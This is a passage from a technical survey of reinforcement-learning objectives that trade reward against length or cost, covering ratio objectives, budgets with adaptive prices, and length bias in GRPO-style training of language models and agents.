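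This is why Nägele and colleagues add the reward and step count so far to what the agent observes. They prove that every policy then has the same expected score in the converted problem as under the original goal, so any standard training method applies. Earlier methods that left out this information failed to find the best policy in a two-step example with a different goal, the minimum reward.

Nägele and colleagues also tried the conversion on the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's average return by its variability. Training on the exact ratio gave a higher score in the training years than training on the usual step-by-step approximation (13.3 against 10.5), but in later test years the two scores were nearly equal (0.51 and 0.53). They attribute this to overfitting, so a more exact objective may only fit the training data better.

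### How to find the best ratio

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent's task. It lists the possible states and actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. If the designer knows all these probabilities, a computer can calculate the best policy for a long-run ratio without trial and error.

The calculation uses the share of time the agent spends on each action in each state. Average reward and average cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so maximizing the ratio of reward to cost is a fractional linear program. The Charnes–Cooper transformation rescales the shares so that the denominator equals 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program.

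von Essen and Jobstmann prove that some best policy always picks a single action in each state and needs no memory of earlier steps. This is a real practical advantage over the mean of ratios, which requires a running record. Their method gives the full reduction for processes in which every policy settles into one recurring set of states, and they outline how to extend it to others. Unlike some earlier work, it allows steps that add nothing to the denominator. Their example is a server that should receive as few requests as possible for each useful reply it sends. The server must also never reply to both of its clients at once, and this rule stands outside the ratio, so the server can't trade it away for efficiency.

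Guck, Hatefi and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Timed and Long-Run Objectives for Markov Automata*, use long-run ratios for systems whose waits have random lengths. They find the highest or lowest share of time that a system can spend in a set of states by solving a ratio problem in an ordinary Markov decision process. The same mathematics therefore works when L measures time and steps take different amounts of it.

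Chen and colleagues maximise a robot's ratio of reward to cost, but also require it to keep returning to certain target states for ever, with probability one. They note that without such a task, a system may maximise its efficiency "by doing useless things". They assume that every action has a positive cost and that the designer knows the probabilities.

In the simplest case, where the robot can get from any state to any other, they find the most efficient policy while ignoring the task, choose a second policy that visits every state, and mix a little of the second into the first. They prove that the right mixture comes within any chosen margin of the best possible efficiency.

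The cargo ship shows why they settle for getting within a margin of the best average. The ship earns the most, 3 per day, by shuttling between ports Y and Z. Suppose it must also keep visiting X for ever. The detour that loses the least is the loop through all three ports, which earns 15 in six days when the shuttle would have earned 18. One detour every 100 days gives 2.97 per day, and one every 1,000 days gives 2.997. Rarer visits always raise the average, so no regular schedule is the best. A designer who needs the ship in X every month must specify that, because "for ever" allows gaps of any length.

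If the designer doesn't know the probabilities, the agent can learn the price as it goes. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies a version of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience. The main difference from ordinary Q-learning is that the algorithm subtracts its current estimate of the best reward rate from every reward. This estimate is the price of a step, and the best reward rate is what an average step would earn under the best policy.

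That version divides by the number of steps. *Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Aware Markov Decision Processes* (Suttle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) allows any suitable cost in the denominator and gives two algorithms for maximising the ratio of long-run average reward to long-run average cost. One extends Q-learning and adjusts its estimates at two speeds. The paper proves that this algorithm converges to the best policy with probability 1 when it stores a separate value for every state and action.

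The other is an actor-critic method, in which one part chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how good they are. The proof for this method applies when the critic's estimates are weighted sums of fixed features, and it guarantees that learning converges, but not necessarily to the best policy. Language models are far outside both guarantees because they have too many states for a table and their networks aren't weighted sums of fixed features.

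### Budgets and adaptive prices

A designer may know how much activity to allow without knowing how much reward a unit of it is worth. The natural goal is then to maximise E[R] while keeping E[L] at or below a budget. Instead of choosing the price in advance, the designer finds the value that makes the agent use the whole budget. This price equals the extra reward that one more unit of budget would bring. If the agent can maximise E[R] without using the whole budget, the price is zero.

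Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability 1 − e^(−t) after t units of work, and each task also needs 1 unit of setup. We match the three approaches so that they start with the same behaviour. The agent works for 1.15 units per task and succeeds 68% of the time, and the price is 0.32. The agent then becomes twice as fast, so its probability of success becomes 1 − e^(−2t).

| Goal | New price | New working time | New chance of success |
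|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ratio of means | 0.44 | 0.75 | 78% |
| Fixed price of 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 84% |
| Budget of 1.15 units of work | 0.20 | 1.15 | 90% |

All three agents succeed more often than before, but they use their new speed differently. Under the ratio, the agent uses most of it to finish sooner, while the budgeted agent uses all of it to succeed more often. Their reward rates differ only slightly. The budgeted agent earns 0.42 successes per unit of activity, against a maximum of 0.44. In this example, accepting a rate about 6% lower reduces failures from 22% to 10%.

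Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, train language models with a budget of this kind. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. After each round of training they update the price:

new λ = λ + α × (mean length / target length − 1),

where α is a small step size, and they keep λ within a fixed range. This is called a dual update. If responses are too long on average, λ rises and the next round penalises length more heavily. If they are shorter than the target, λ falls. For their smaller model, the target is 4,000 tokens, λ starts at 0.1 and α is 0.005. If responses average 8,000 tokens, λ rises to 0.105 after one update.

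In the textbook version of the reward, a response shorter than the target would earn a bonus, so an agent could raise its score just by giving short answers. *LEASH* removes this bonus and penalises only the tokens above the target. With a target of 4,000 tokens and λ = 0.1, a correct answer scores 1 if it is within the target and 0.9 if it is 8,000 tokens long.

The method also keeps every reward between −1 and 1. Since a wrong answer already scores −1, its extra tokens carry no penalty. They still count towards the mean length, so long wrong answers can raise the price applied to correct answers. These changes probably make training safer, but the agent is no longer solving exactly the problem that defines the budget.

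Li, Ma and colleagues compared the adaptive price with a fixed one on four mathematics competitions, using models with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

| Model and target | Before training | Fixed price | Adaptive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, 4,000 tokens | 33.1%, 15,727 tokens | 31.5%, 6,635 tokens | 33.9%, 5,873 tokens |
| 4 billion, 12,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 tokens | 73.5%, 15,953 tokens | 74.6%, 14,428 tokens |
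| 4 billion, 8,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 tokens | 69.9%, 12,072 tokens | 70.1%, 12,042 tokens |

The adaptive price gave shorter and more accurate answers than the fixed price in the first two comparisons and made almost no difference in the third. Each fixed price was the adaptive run's starting value, so the results don't show that adapting beats a well-chosen fixed price. All the models exceeded their targets on these tests. The budget applied to the average over the training questions, and the competition questions may well be harder.

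*When Rewards Disagree* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides a more useful comparison because it tests several fixed prices. It trains a model to reason about videos, with separate rewards for format, accuracy and brevity. The brevity reward is 1 up to 1,596 tokens and falls to 0 at 4,096. One baseline replaces the brevity reward's fixed weight with the dual update from *LEASH*, using a target of 2,500 tokens, a starting weight of 1 and a step size of 0.01.

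One test is to find when an event happens in a short clip. An answer counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true intervals is at least half as long as their union.

| Weight on brevity, relative to accuracy | Correct | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.1% | 1,180 |
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 931 |
| 2 | 37.8% | 468 |
| Dual update | 40.2% | 556 |
| Separate weights for each question | 43.4% | 579 |

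A moderate weight on brevity didn't harm accuracy, but one four times as large lowered it by about five percentage points. Linear interpolation between those two results gives a score of about 38.8% for a fixed weight that produces 556 tokens. The dual update scored slightly higher, which is some evidence for adapting the weight, though from only one test.

The last row shows the paper's own method, which sets new weights for each question by comparing the rewards of several responses. It gives more weight to rewards that conflict with the others. With responses of nearly the same length, it scored higher than the dual update on all nine of the paper's accuracy measures. *When Rewards Disagree* argues that a single price is unsuitable because responses to some questions can be shortened more than others.

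I don't think that follows, because a single price already lets hard questions run longer, since extra tokens are worth more there. In theory, a single price is also the best way to divide a shared budget. If the last token added more reward on one question than on another, moving tokens from the second to the first would raise total reward. The advantage of separate weights more likely comes from how the model learns during training than from the final trade-off. A drawback of separate weights is that nobody has chosen what a token is worth, so it is hard to say what price is being applied.

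λ also doesn't fully control the price in these experiments, because both papers divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same question. Suppose a model gives four correct answers, three within the target and one at twice the target. At λ = 0.1, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, so the long answer's advantage is −1.73 and the others' are 0.58. At λ = 0.001, the last reward is 0.999, but the advantages are virtually the same. When all the answers are correct, even a tiny λ therefore pushes the model toward shorter answers about as strongly as a large one. The size of λ matters when a group contains both correct and incorrect answers.

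### Fixing the outcomes and shortening the path

Ratios, prices and budgets let an agent give up some reward to finish in fewer steps. Another approach fixes how often the agent reaches each outcome, then minimises the number of steps it takes.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are models that build an object one step at a time. The designer gives every possible finished object x a positive reward R(x), and the model learns to produce x with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the rewards. An object with twice the reward should therefore appear twice as often. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would instead try to produce only the object with the highest reward.

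If the model can return to earlier states, it can produce the right objects with the right probabilities and still take any number of unnecessary steps. In *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks*, Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026) study what happens when such a model also minimises the expected length of its runs. They define the flow through a state as Z times the expected number of visits to it. Each step visits one state, so the total flow through all the states between the start and the final stop, divided by Z, is the expected number of steps.

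A GFlowNet must produce each outcome with a fixed probability, so its expected path length can't be lower than the average shortest distance to those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Morozov and colleagues prove that it reaches this minimum if and only if it always takes a shortest path to the outcome it produces. Suppose it must produce x, which is two steps away, three quarters of the time, and y, which is six steps away, one quarter of the time. The minimum expected length is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. If x and y were each worth 1, an agent that maximised reward per step would produce only x, because that earns 0.5 per step, while the required mix earns at most 0.33. The GFlowNet has to keep producing y a quarter of the time, so it can save steps only by taking shorter paths to the same outcomes.

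Morozov and colleagues use the theorem to find short routes through large networks, such as the positions of a Rubik's Cube. They treat the solved cube as the start, reverse all the moves, and make every position an equally likely endpoint. A GFlowNet also learns a backward policy, which retraces a path from its endpoint to the start. If the expected path length is minimal, the backward policy solves the cube from any position in the fewest moves. On cubes of up to 4×4×4, they report solutions about as short as those of the best specialised learning methods, with less searching. The theory also extends to moves with unequal weights, where the model minimises the total weight of a path instead of the number of moves.

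In practice, the training program can't minimise length exactly while holding the outcomes fixed, so it adds λ times the flow to a loss that measures how far the model is from matching the chosen probabilities. A designer therefore still has to choose the price, λ. If it is too high, training could shorten trajectories by making the model match those probabilities less closely.

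## What happens when the division is made in the training loss?

A designer can end up with a ratio objective unintentionally. In its usual form, GRPO leaves the reward unchanged (typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one) but divides each response's contribution to the training loss by the response's length. This has much the same effect as training on reward per token, except that GRPO also subtracts a baseline from every reward. Wrong answers then end up with negative scores, which move closer to zero when divided by a greater length. The model's score therefore rises when its correct answers get shorter and when its wrong answers get longer.

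### The factor in GRPO's objective

Let G be the number of responses that GRPO samples for each question, and let Âᵢ be the advantage of response i, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write the objective that training maximises as

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ Âᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ) ],

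where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability that the model now gives to token t, divided by the probability that it gave the token when it produced the response. The clip function limits this ratio to a narrow range around 1, so a single batch can't move the model very far. When the responses are fresh, every ratio is 1 and the clipping does nothing.

The factor 1/|oᵢ| turns the sum over a response's tokens into an average, so each token's weight depends on the response's length. Suppose a group has two correct responses with reward 1 and two wrong ones with reward 0, and each pair has one response of 100 tokens and one of 400. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the wrong ones. Leaving out the factor 1/G, which all four share, each token has a weight of +0.01 in the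 short correct response and +0.0025 in the long correct one. The corresponding weights in the wrong responses are −0.01 and −0.0025. A token in a short response therefore counts four times as much as one in a long response, whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Which goal does this update pursue?

Policy gradient methods rest on an identity. For any score f(o) that depends only on the response o,

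∇E[f(o)] = E[f(o) ∇log π(o)],

where π(o) is the probability that the model produces the whole response. So if an update multiplies each response's ∇log π(o) by some score, it raises the average of that score. To find out what GRPO optimises, we only need to find the score.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) drops the clipping and an optional penalty for moving away from a reference model. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so the paper takes it outside the sum, leaving Âᵢ/|oᵢ| multiplied by the sum of the token ratios. For responses just sampled from the current model, the gradient of that sum is ∇log π(oᵢ). The response's score, meaning the factor that multiplies this gradient, is therefore its advantage divided by its length.

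If we use the plain reward as the advantage, with no baseline, the score is R/L and the update follows the gradient of E[R/L], the mean of ratios. If we subtract a baseline b, hold it fixed and leave out the standard deviation, the update follows the gradient of

E[(R − b)/L].

This derivation assumes that the responses come from the current model and that nothing is clipped. Training programs often make several updates on the same batch, so the result is exact only for the first update. The baseline also depends on the model's success rate on each question, so the goal shifts as the model improves. The standard deviation matters less because all the responses to a question share it, so it changes how much the question counts but not which responses the update favours.

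Subtracting a baseline normally makes training less noisy without changing its goal. If the score is a constant b, its average is b whatever the model does, so the gradient is zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues prove this one token at a time, and the proof requires that the baseline doesn't depend on the token the model is choosing. After the division, the update subtracts b/L instead of b. L depends on the model's choices, most obviously on when it produces the end token. This adds the term −b∇E[1/L] to the gradient, and the term is zero only if the model has no influence on length.

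For example, suppose a model can give only two answers to a question, one of 10 tokens and one of 100, and both are wrong and earn 0. Let the baseline b be 0.25. (In GRPO, b would be zero if every response in the group were wrong, but a fixed baseline makes the effect easy to see.) Without the division, both answers score −0.25, and discouraging them equally changes nothing because their probabilities must add up to 1. With the division, they score −0.025 and −0.0025. The update discourages the short answer more, so the long one becomes more likely even though it earns no more reward.

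With rewards of 0 and 1, a correct response scores (1 − b)/L and a wrong one scores −b/L. Making a correct response 1% shorter raises its score by about 1%, and making a wrong one 1% longer moves its score about 1% closer to zero. Dividing by length therefore favours longer wrong answers, as it does when rewards are negative, even though the designer never set a negative reward.

A model usually can't predict whether its answer will be right. Suppose an approach to a question succeeds with probability q and always takes L tokens. Its average score is (q − b)/L, where b is the model's average success rate on that question. Training therefore pushes the model to shorten approaches that succeed more often than b and to lengthen those that succeed less often.

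The derivation predicts that the length gap between long wrong answers and short correct ones will widen, but it doesn't predict how the average length will change. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if the correct and wrong responses are equally long, as in the group of four, making them all 10% longer leaves the group's total score unchanged. If the correct ones are shorter, doing so lowers the total. The change in average length therefore depends on how well the model can lengthen its bad attempts without lengthening its good ones.

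### Dr. GRPO

In early 2025 many people took longer responses as a sign that a model was learning to reason. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that its developers trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions, wrote steadily longer responses during training, and a common explanation was that it had learned to reflect on its own work. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that some of this growth may come from the factor 1/|o|.

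They also looked for this division in five open-source programs for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method whose formula doesn't contain it. All five (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) divided the loss by the length of the response. The researchers suspect that the habit comes from pretraining, where programs pack text into windows of a fixed size. Dividing by a constant length does no harm there. In reinforcement learning the lengths vary, so dividing by them changes the goal of training.

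The correction, called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both the factor 1/|o| and the division by the standard deviation. The code divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens a response may have. The score of a response is then proportional to R − b, the baseline cancels again, and training raises E[R].

They tested Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model not yet trained to follow instructions. They trained it on questions from the MATH training set, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On five sets of test questions, wrong answers were much shorter after training with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, though the researchers show these lengths only in a plot. Responses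 from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and extra mathematical pretraining also grew longer under GRPO, and much less so under Dr. GRPO.

This is what the derivation predicts for wrong answers, but the experiment removes both 1/|o| and the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. If a model gets a question right one time in eight, the standard deviation is 0.33, against 0.5 for a question it gets right half the time, so the harder question counts about one and a half times as much per unit of R − b. Hard questions also tend to draw long responses, so some of the difference in length could come from the change in how much each question counts. A run that removed only 1/|o| would separate the two effects.

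### A dispute about the cause

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, agree that training makes wrong answers longer and correct ones shorter, but explain it differently, starting from PPO, which trains a second network to predict the final reward. Let D be the actual reward minus the network's prediction just before the end. With the common setting λ = 0.95, the last token gets an advantage of about D, the one before it 0.95D, the one before that about 0.90D, and so on. These advantages add up to about 20D however long the response is, so their average over T tokens is about 20D/T.

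If D is −0.5, the average is −0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and −0.001 for one of 10,000. A longer wrong response therefore has a lower loss. But T is in the denominator only because the program averages the loss over the response's length. If it added up the tokens' losses instead, the total would be about the same at any length. For PPO, this explanation therefore depends on the same division that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in the five programs.

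Fatemi and colleagues support their account with an experiment on four olympiad problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could never solve, so every response earned −0.5. The loss fell as the responses grew longer. This fits their account, but the formula for the loss contains 1/T, so longer responses would lower the loss whatever had made them longer. The theorem also assumes that D keeps the same sign as the reward. If the second network learned to predict −0.5 for every response, D would shrink to zero and the push toward longer responses would disappear.

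Fatemi and colleagues argue, against Liu, Chen and colleagues, that looking only at the divisor in GRPO is misleading, because a longer response also adds terms to the sum. This is true of the value of the loss, since the average over tokens on fresh responses is Â whatever the length. But training follows the gradient of the loss, and the gradient of the longer sum is ∇log π(o) for the whole response. The derivation of E[(R − b)/L] already includes all of those terms, and the preference for length is still there.

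Their explanation for GRPO, which concerns the token that ends a response, can't by itself account for responses getting steadily longer. If a response was wrong, the update makes its ending token less likely at that point, so the model becomes more likely to continue. This happens with or without division by length. But the same update also makes all the earlier tokens in the response less likely, which makes every alternative at those points more likely, including stopping. Without the division, and with an accurate baseline, the update follows the gradient of E[R], so the two effects leave no preference for length on average.

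They come closer to Liu, Chen and colleagues in a theorem about two correct responses of different lengths. Under similar conditions, the first token of the shorter response gets a larger update, and how much larger depends on the ratio of the lengths. If the shorter response has 100 tokens and the longer one has 400, the shorter one's first token gets about four times the update, as in the group of four.

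Fatemi and colleagues also trained with GRPO on problems the model couldn't solve. Every response in a group has the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the policy loss stays at zero. This agrees with the derivation, because b is zero and so the push towards longer wrong answers, b/L, is too. GRPO therefore lengthens wrong answers only on problems the model sometimes gets right.

Long wrong answers don't on their own show that a model was trained with a loss divided by length, because hard questions can make responses both longer and more often wrong. On MATH500, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. Phi-4, which isn't a reasoning model, averaged 529 and 1,107. Testing the effect of the division requires comparing the same model trained with and without it.

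### When responses shrink instead

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, found the opposite problem, with responses collapsing to shorter lengths. They studied Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that keeps training stable for models made of many specialised sub-networks. GSPO compares the old and new probabilities of a whole response of |y| tokens instead of comparing them token by token:

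s = (π_new(y) / π_old(y))^(1/|y|).

GSPO's objective has no explicit average over tokens, but the exponent 1/|y| brings the same factor into the gradient. GSPO and GRPO make identical updates on responses just sampled from the current policy. The difference between them must arise later, when the ratios move away from 1 and clipping begins.

GSPO discards many more tokens than GRPO because it clips whole responses rather than single tokens. Liu, Yin and colleagues also used an uneven clipping range, from 0.998 to 1.0025. A wrong response drops out of the update once its ratio falls by 0.2%, while a correct one stays until its ratio rises by 0.25%. They argue that more wrong responses than correct ones drop out, which removes part of the push towards longer answers and leaves the push towards shorter ones. This would upset the balance that holds when the advantages in a group sum to zero.

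They consider the length bias minor in GRPO because correct and wrong responses contribute about equally to each update, but they did not test this by removing the factor from GRPO. They also say that low accuracy leads to longer responses and high accuracy to shorter ones, which is harder to reconcile with a group-mean baseline. Even when only one response in four is right, its advantage of 0.75 balances the three of −0.25. The contributions become unequal only if correct and wrong responses differ in length or clipping affects them unevenly.

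The main comparison used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both text and images, and changed only the loss. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. The collapse in length also depended on the training questions. It occurred with ViRL39K, a collection of questions about charts, diagrams and science, but when the training data also included mathematics questions that need longer reasoning, responses grew under GSPO too.

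The paper's correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the factor in the gradient. The paper compares LUSPO with GSPO on two text-only models. The accuracy figures below are averages over mathematics tests (four for the 7-billion-parameter model and two for the 30-billion-parameter model), and the response lengths come from a validation set.

| Model | GSPO | LUSPO |
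|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3%, 2,611 tokens | 41.3%, 3,940 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.0%, 6,757 tokens | 80.0%, 11,014 tokens |

Removing the division made responses about one and a half times as long and more accurate. Dr. GRPO, which removes the same factor, made wrong responses shorter. These results are compatible because the division favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones, and removing it takes away both pressures. Whether the average length rises or falls depends on the model, the questions and the clipping, so removing the factor to save tokens may well produce longer responses.

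### One average over all tokens

Another correction is to add up the loss over all the tokens in a batch and divide once by their total number. People call this token-level normalisation or the token mean. DAPO, a training recipe from 2025, made it popular. For the group of four, with the shared factor 1/G left out as before, the weights on each token are as follows. (The constant for Dr. GRPO is set at 1,000 tokens.)

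| Loss | Correct, 100 tokens | Correct, 400 tokens | Wrong, 100 tokens | Wrong, 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.01 | +0.0025 | −0.01 | −0.0025 |
| Token mean | +0.004 | +0.004 | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.0005 | +0.0005 | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |

Under the token mean and Dr. GRPO, a token's weight doesn't depend on the length of its own response. A 400-token response therefore has four times the total weight of a 100-token one, whereas GRPO gives them equal totals. Dr. GRPO's divisor never changes, while the token mean's grows when a batch contains long responses. Within any one batch, both methods weight the tokens in the same proportions, apart from the effect of the standard deviation.

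The token mean doesn't always stop responses from growing, as it should if dividing by length were the main reason they grow. Shrivastava and colleagues report that responses from Microsoft's reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus grew from about 4,000 tokens to 14,000 in 100 training steps, even though its loss used token-level normalisation.

A simple explanation is that longer responses were more often correct, in which case an unbiased update should lengthen them. Liu, Yin and colleagues call this reward-driven growth and distinguish it from growth caused by the loss. The token mean also gives long correct responses a larger total weight than GRPO does, so training reinforces length more strongly in a model that already produces long responses. The Phi-4 observation shows that fixing the loss isn't enough to keep responses short, but we can't tell from it how fast they would have grown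 under GRPO's original division.

### Agents that take many turns

An agent that browses the web or runs code acts over several turns and may write hundreds of tokens in each. Its designer can divide the loss by the number of turns, the number of tokens or both, and each choice gives a different objective.

*AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with 8 billion parameters to do tasks on websites using screenshots, clicks and typing. The tasks had limits of 10, 20 or 30 steps, depending on difficulty. At the start of training, successful runs averaged 5.1 steps and failed runs 12.5, mostly because failed runs used up all their steps. The standard loss for such agents divides each run's contribution by its number of steps. A token in an average failed run therefore had about 2.4 times less weight than if the run had been as short as an average success.

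Bai and colleagues divided the loss by a constant, 10, instead of by the number of steps. Overall test reward stayed almost the same, but runs became shorter and the agent wrote fewer tokens per step. Under the standard loss, the text per step grew by about a third, to around 240 tokens. Much of this growth came from a memory that the agent rewrites at every step, to which it added roughly one new entry each time, often with a vague label such as "current_step". With the constant, 65% of runs ended with the same set of labels they started with, compared with 7% under the standard loss.

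The saving in computation was moderate. Total time per training step fell over training by 18–19% with the constant and by 4–5% with the standard loss. The paper also attributes its largest gains on harder tasks to the constant, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the two losses achieved nearly the same test reward. Those gains may come more from the other differences between its full method and the earlier system.

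Bai and colleagues attribute the longer runs to the weak penalty on long failures. The derivation partly supports this, since dividing by steps makes it worthwhile to fail slowly, but it doesn't predict longer runs overall. Suppose 35% of runs succeed, which is in the middle of the range they report, and every success takes 5.1 steps and every failure 12.5. The combined push to shorten successes is then about 2.4 times as strong as the push to lengthen failures. For runs to get longer overall, the agent would have to lengthen its failures without lengthening its successes much. This is possible because the agent can often see that a run is going badly, but the paper doesn't measure whether it happens.

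One of their checks fits the explanation poorly. They also trained with RAFT++, which learns only from successful runs and still divides by the number of steps. With no baseline and no failures in the update, it optimizes the mean of ratios, E[R/L], which gives the agent no reason to lengthen anything. Yet the agent's memory still grew, though less than under GRPO. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that the division is to blame, since both methods share it, but the cause could equally be something else, such as the instruction to add to the memory at each step. When they kept the division but told the agent to compress its memory, it edited less, but still more than the untrained model. Training RAFT++ with the constant would help show whether the division is the cause. All the results come from single runs, so small differences may be chance.

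The released code makes the correction in a slightly different place. According to the project's documentation, AsyncWebRL's *Algorithm Design*, the code divides each run's advantage by 10 and then averages the loss over all the response tokens in the batch. Because the 10 is the same for every run, the relative weights are the same as with the token mean.

Designers of such agents also have to decide how to calculate the baseline. Trajectory-level normalisation counts each run's reward once. Turn-level normalisation, which several public programs use, copies the reward to every turn before calculating the mean and standard deviation, so longer runs count more. Suppose a group contains a correct run of 5 turns with reward 1 and a wrong run of 10 turns with reward 0. Trajectory-level normalisation gives a mean of 0.5 and advantages of +1 and −1. Turn-level normalisation averages 15 rewards,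 five of which are 1, so the mean is one third and the advantages are +1.41 and −0.71.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) proves that if wrong runs have Δ times as many turns as correct ones on average, turn-level normalisation multiplies the advantages of correct runs by √Δ and divides those of wrong runs by √Δ. For the web agents, Δ is about 2.45, so the advantages of correct runs would grow by 57% and those of wrong runs would shrink by 36%.

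This brings back, through the baseline, some of the length preference that the token mean removes. If the wrong run in the example takes 20 turns instead of 10, its advantage rises from −0.71 to −0.50, so the extra length reduces the penalty on each of its tokens. The effect is weaker than under GRPO's original division, where doubling the length halves the weight on each token. It also shrinks in larger groups, because each run has less influence on the mean.

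The paper mainly examines a side effect of the token mean. It studies agents that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code, and adds up the weights on all tool-call tokens. The token mean gives longer runs more total weight, and wrong runs are often longer because the agent tries again after an error. Across 500 batches from one training run, the total for tool calls was negative in 80.8% of batches under the token mean, but would have been negative in only 8.2% if every agent run had equal weight. In 73.6% of batches, the total was negative under the token mean but would have been positive with equal weighting.

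A negative total doesn't necessarily make the agent use its tools less. Adding the same constant to every advantage would change the total, but under the token mean it would leave the average update almost unchanged, because a constant baseline cancels. In the run the paper examines, the share of attempts with a tool call rose slightly, from 68% in the first 200 steps to 72% afterwards. The share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69% to 48%, and accuracy on test questions peaked at 39% and then dropped to 27%. The weights may have contributed to this, but a calculation on batches from a single run can't show how much.

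In the same run, failed attempts grew longer even without division by length. Correct attempts used about 1.1 tool calls throughout, while wrong ones went from 1.1 to 2.0. Part of this increase came from retries, which became more common as more calls failed. At the end of training, the agent made another call on the next turn after 89% of failed first calls and 12% of successful ones.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* keeps the token mean and adjusts the advantages instead. If the average advantage of the tool-call tokens for a question is negative, it raises them all by the same amount to bring the average to zero. It also compares the rewards of attempts with and without tools, and gives the agent extra practice on calls from correct attempts. With all three changes, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 33.2% on six mathematics tests, up from 28.6%. Without the adjustment to negative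 advantages, it averaged 30.3%.

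## What happened when agents were trained on reward per token or per action?

Researchers have used reward per token or per action to choose which responses a model learns from, to set the reward, and to measure the result. The agents' runs became shorter, often with little loss of accuracy. It is hard to tell how much of this came from dividing the reward, because ordinary reinforcement learning can also shorten runs and a plain penalty on length might have worked just as well.

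### Keeping the responses with the most reward per token

In 2025 Shrivastava and colleagues tested using reward per token to choose which responses to train on. Their method, Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), samples 16 responses to each question, divides each response's reward by its length, and keeps the eight with the highest ratios. It then applies GRPO to those eight using their undivided rewards, and computes the baseline and standard deviation from them alone. The other eight get an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

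The starting model was Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions but not yet with reinforcement learning. Training lasted 100 steps and covered 6,400 mathematics problems. The baseline was the same model trained with GRPO on eight responses per question. GFPO also learned from at most eight responses per question, but it had to generate twice as many as GRPO.

The five tests were two years of the AIME competition, a set of olympiad problems (Omni-MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and programming tasks (LiveCodeBench). The figures below are averages over all five.

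| Training | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Share of GRPO's added length removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 9,500 | – |
| GRPO | 72.1% | 13,000 | 0% |
| Shortest 8 of 16 | 73.4% | 12,000 | 29.7% |
| Shortest 4 of 24 | 72.3% | 11,000 | 58.2% |
| Shortest 4, 6 or 8 of 16, by difficulty | 72.9% | 11,400 | 46.0% |
| Highest reward per token, 8 of 16 | 71.7% | 10,200 | 79.5% |

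GRPO lengthened responses from 9,500 tokens to 13,000, and the last column shows the share of that growth each filter removed. The ratio filter removed 79.5% of it, which made responses a little over a fifth shorter than GRPO's.

The reward-per-token filter is most comparable to keeping the shortest 8 of 16 responses, since both sample 16 and keep 8 and differ only in how they rank them. Ranking by reward per token removed well over twice as much of the added length, but accuracy was 1.7 points lower. The difficulty-adaptive filter keeps the shortest four responses to questions that are easy for the current model, six for medium questions and eight for hard ones. It removed less length than the reward-per-token filter but scored 1.2 points higher.

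No filter's accuracy was statistically significantly different from GRPO's. This is only weak evidence that the ratio filter preserved accuracy on AIME 25, where it scored 69.5% and GRPO scored 72.4%. AIME 25 has only 30 questions, so a question-by-question test could easily miss a real drop of three points. The model had scored 64.2% before reinforcement learning, so GRPO added 8.2 points and training with the ratio filter added 5.3. With GRPO, the model answered 70% of the questions correctly at least 70% of the time, compared with 60% of the questions with the ratio filter.

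The ratio filter also scored slightly lower on AIME 24, at 76.4% against 77.7%, but slightly higher on the olympiad, science and programming tests. If the filter reduces accuracy at all, it probably does so mainly on the AIME problems.

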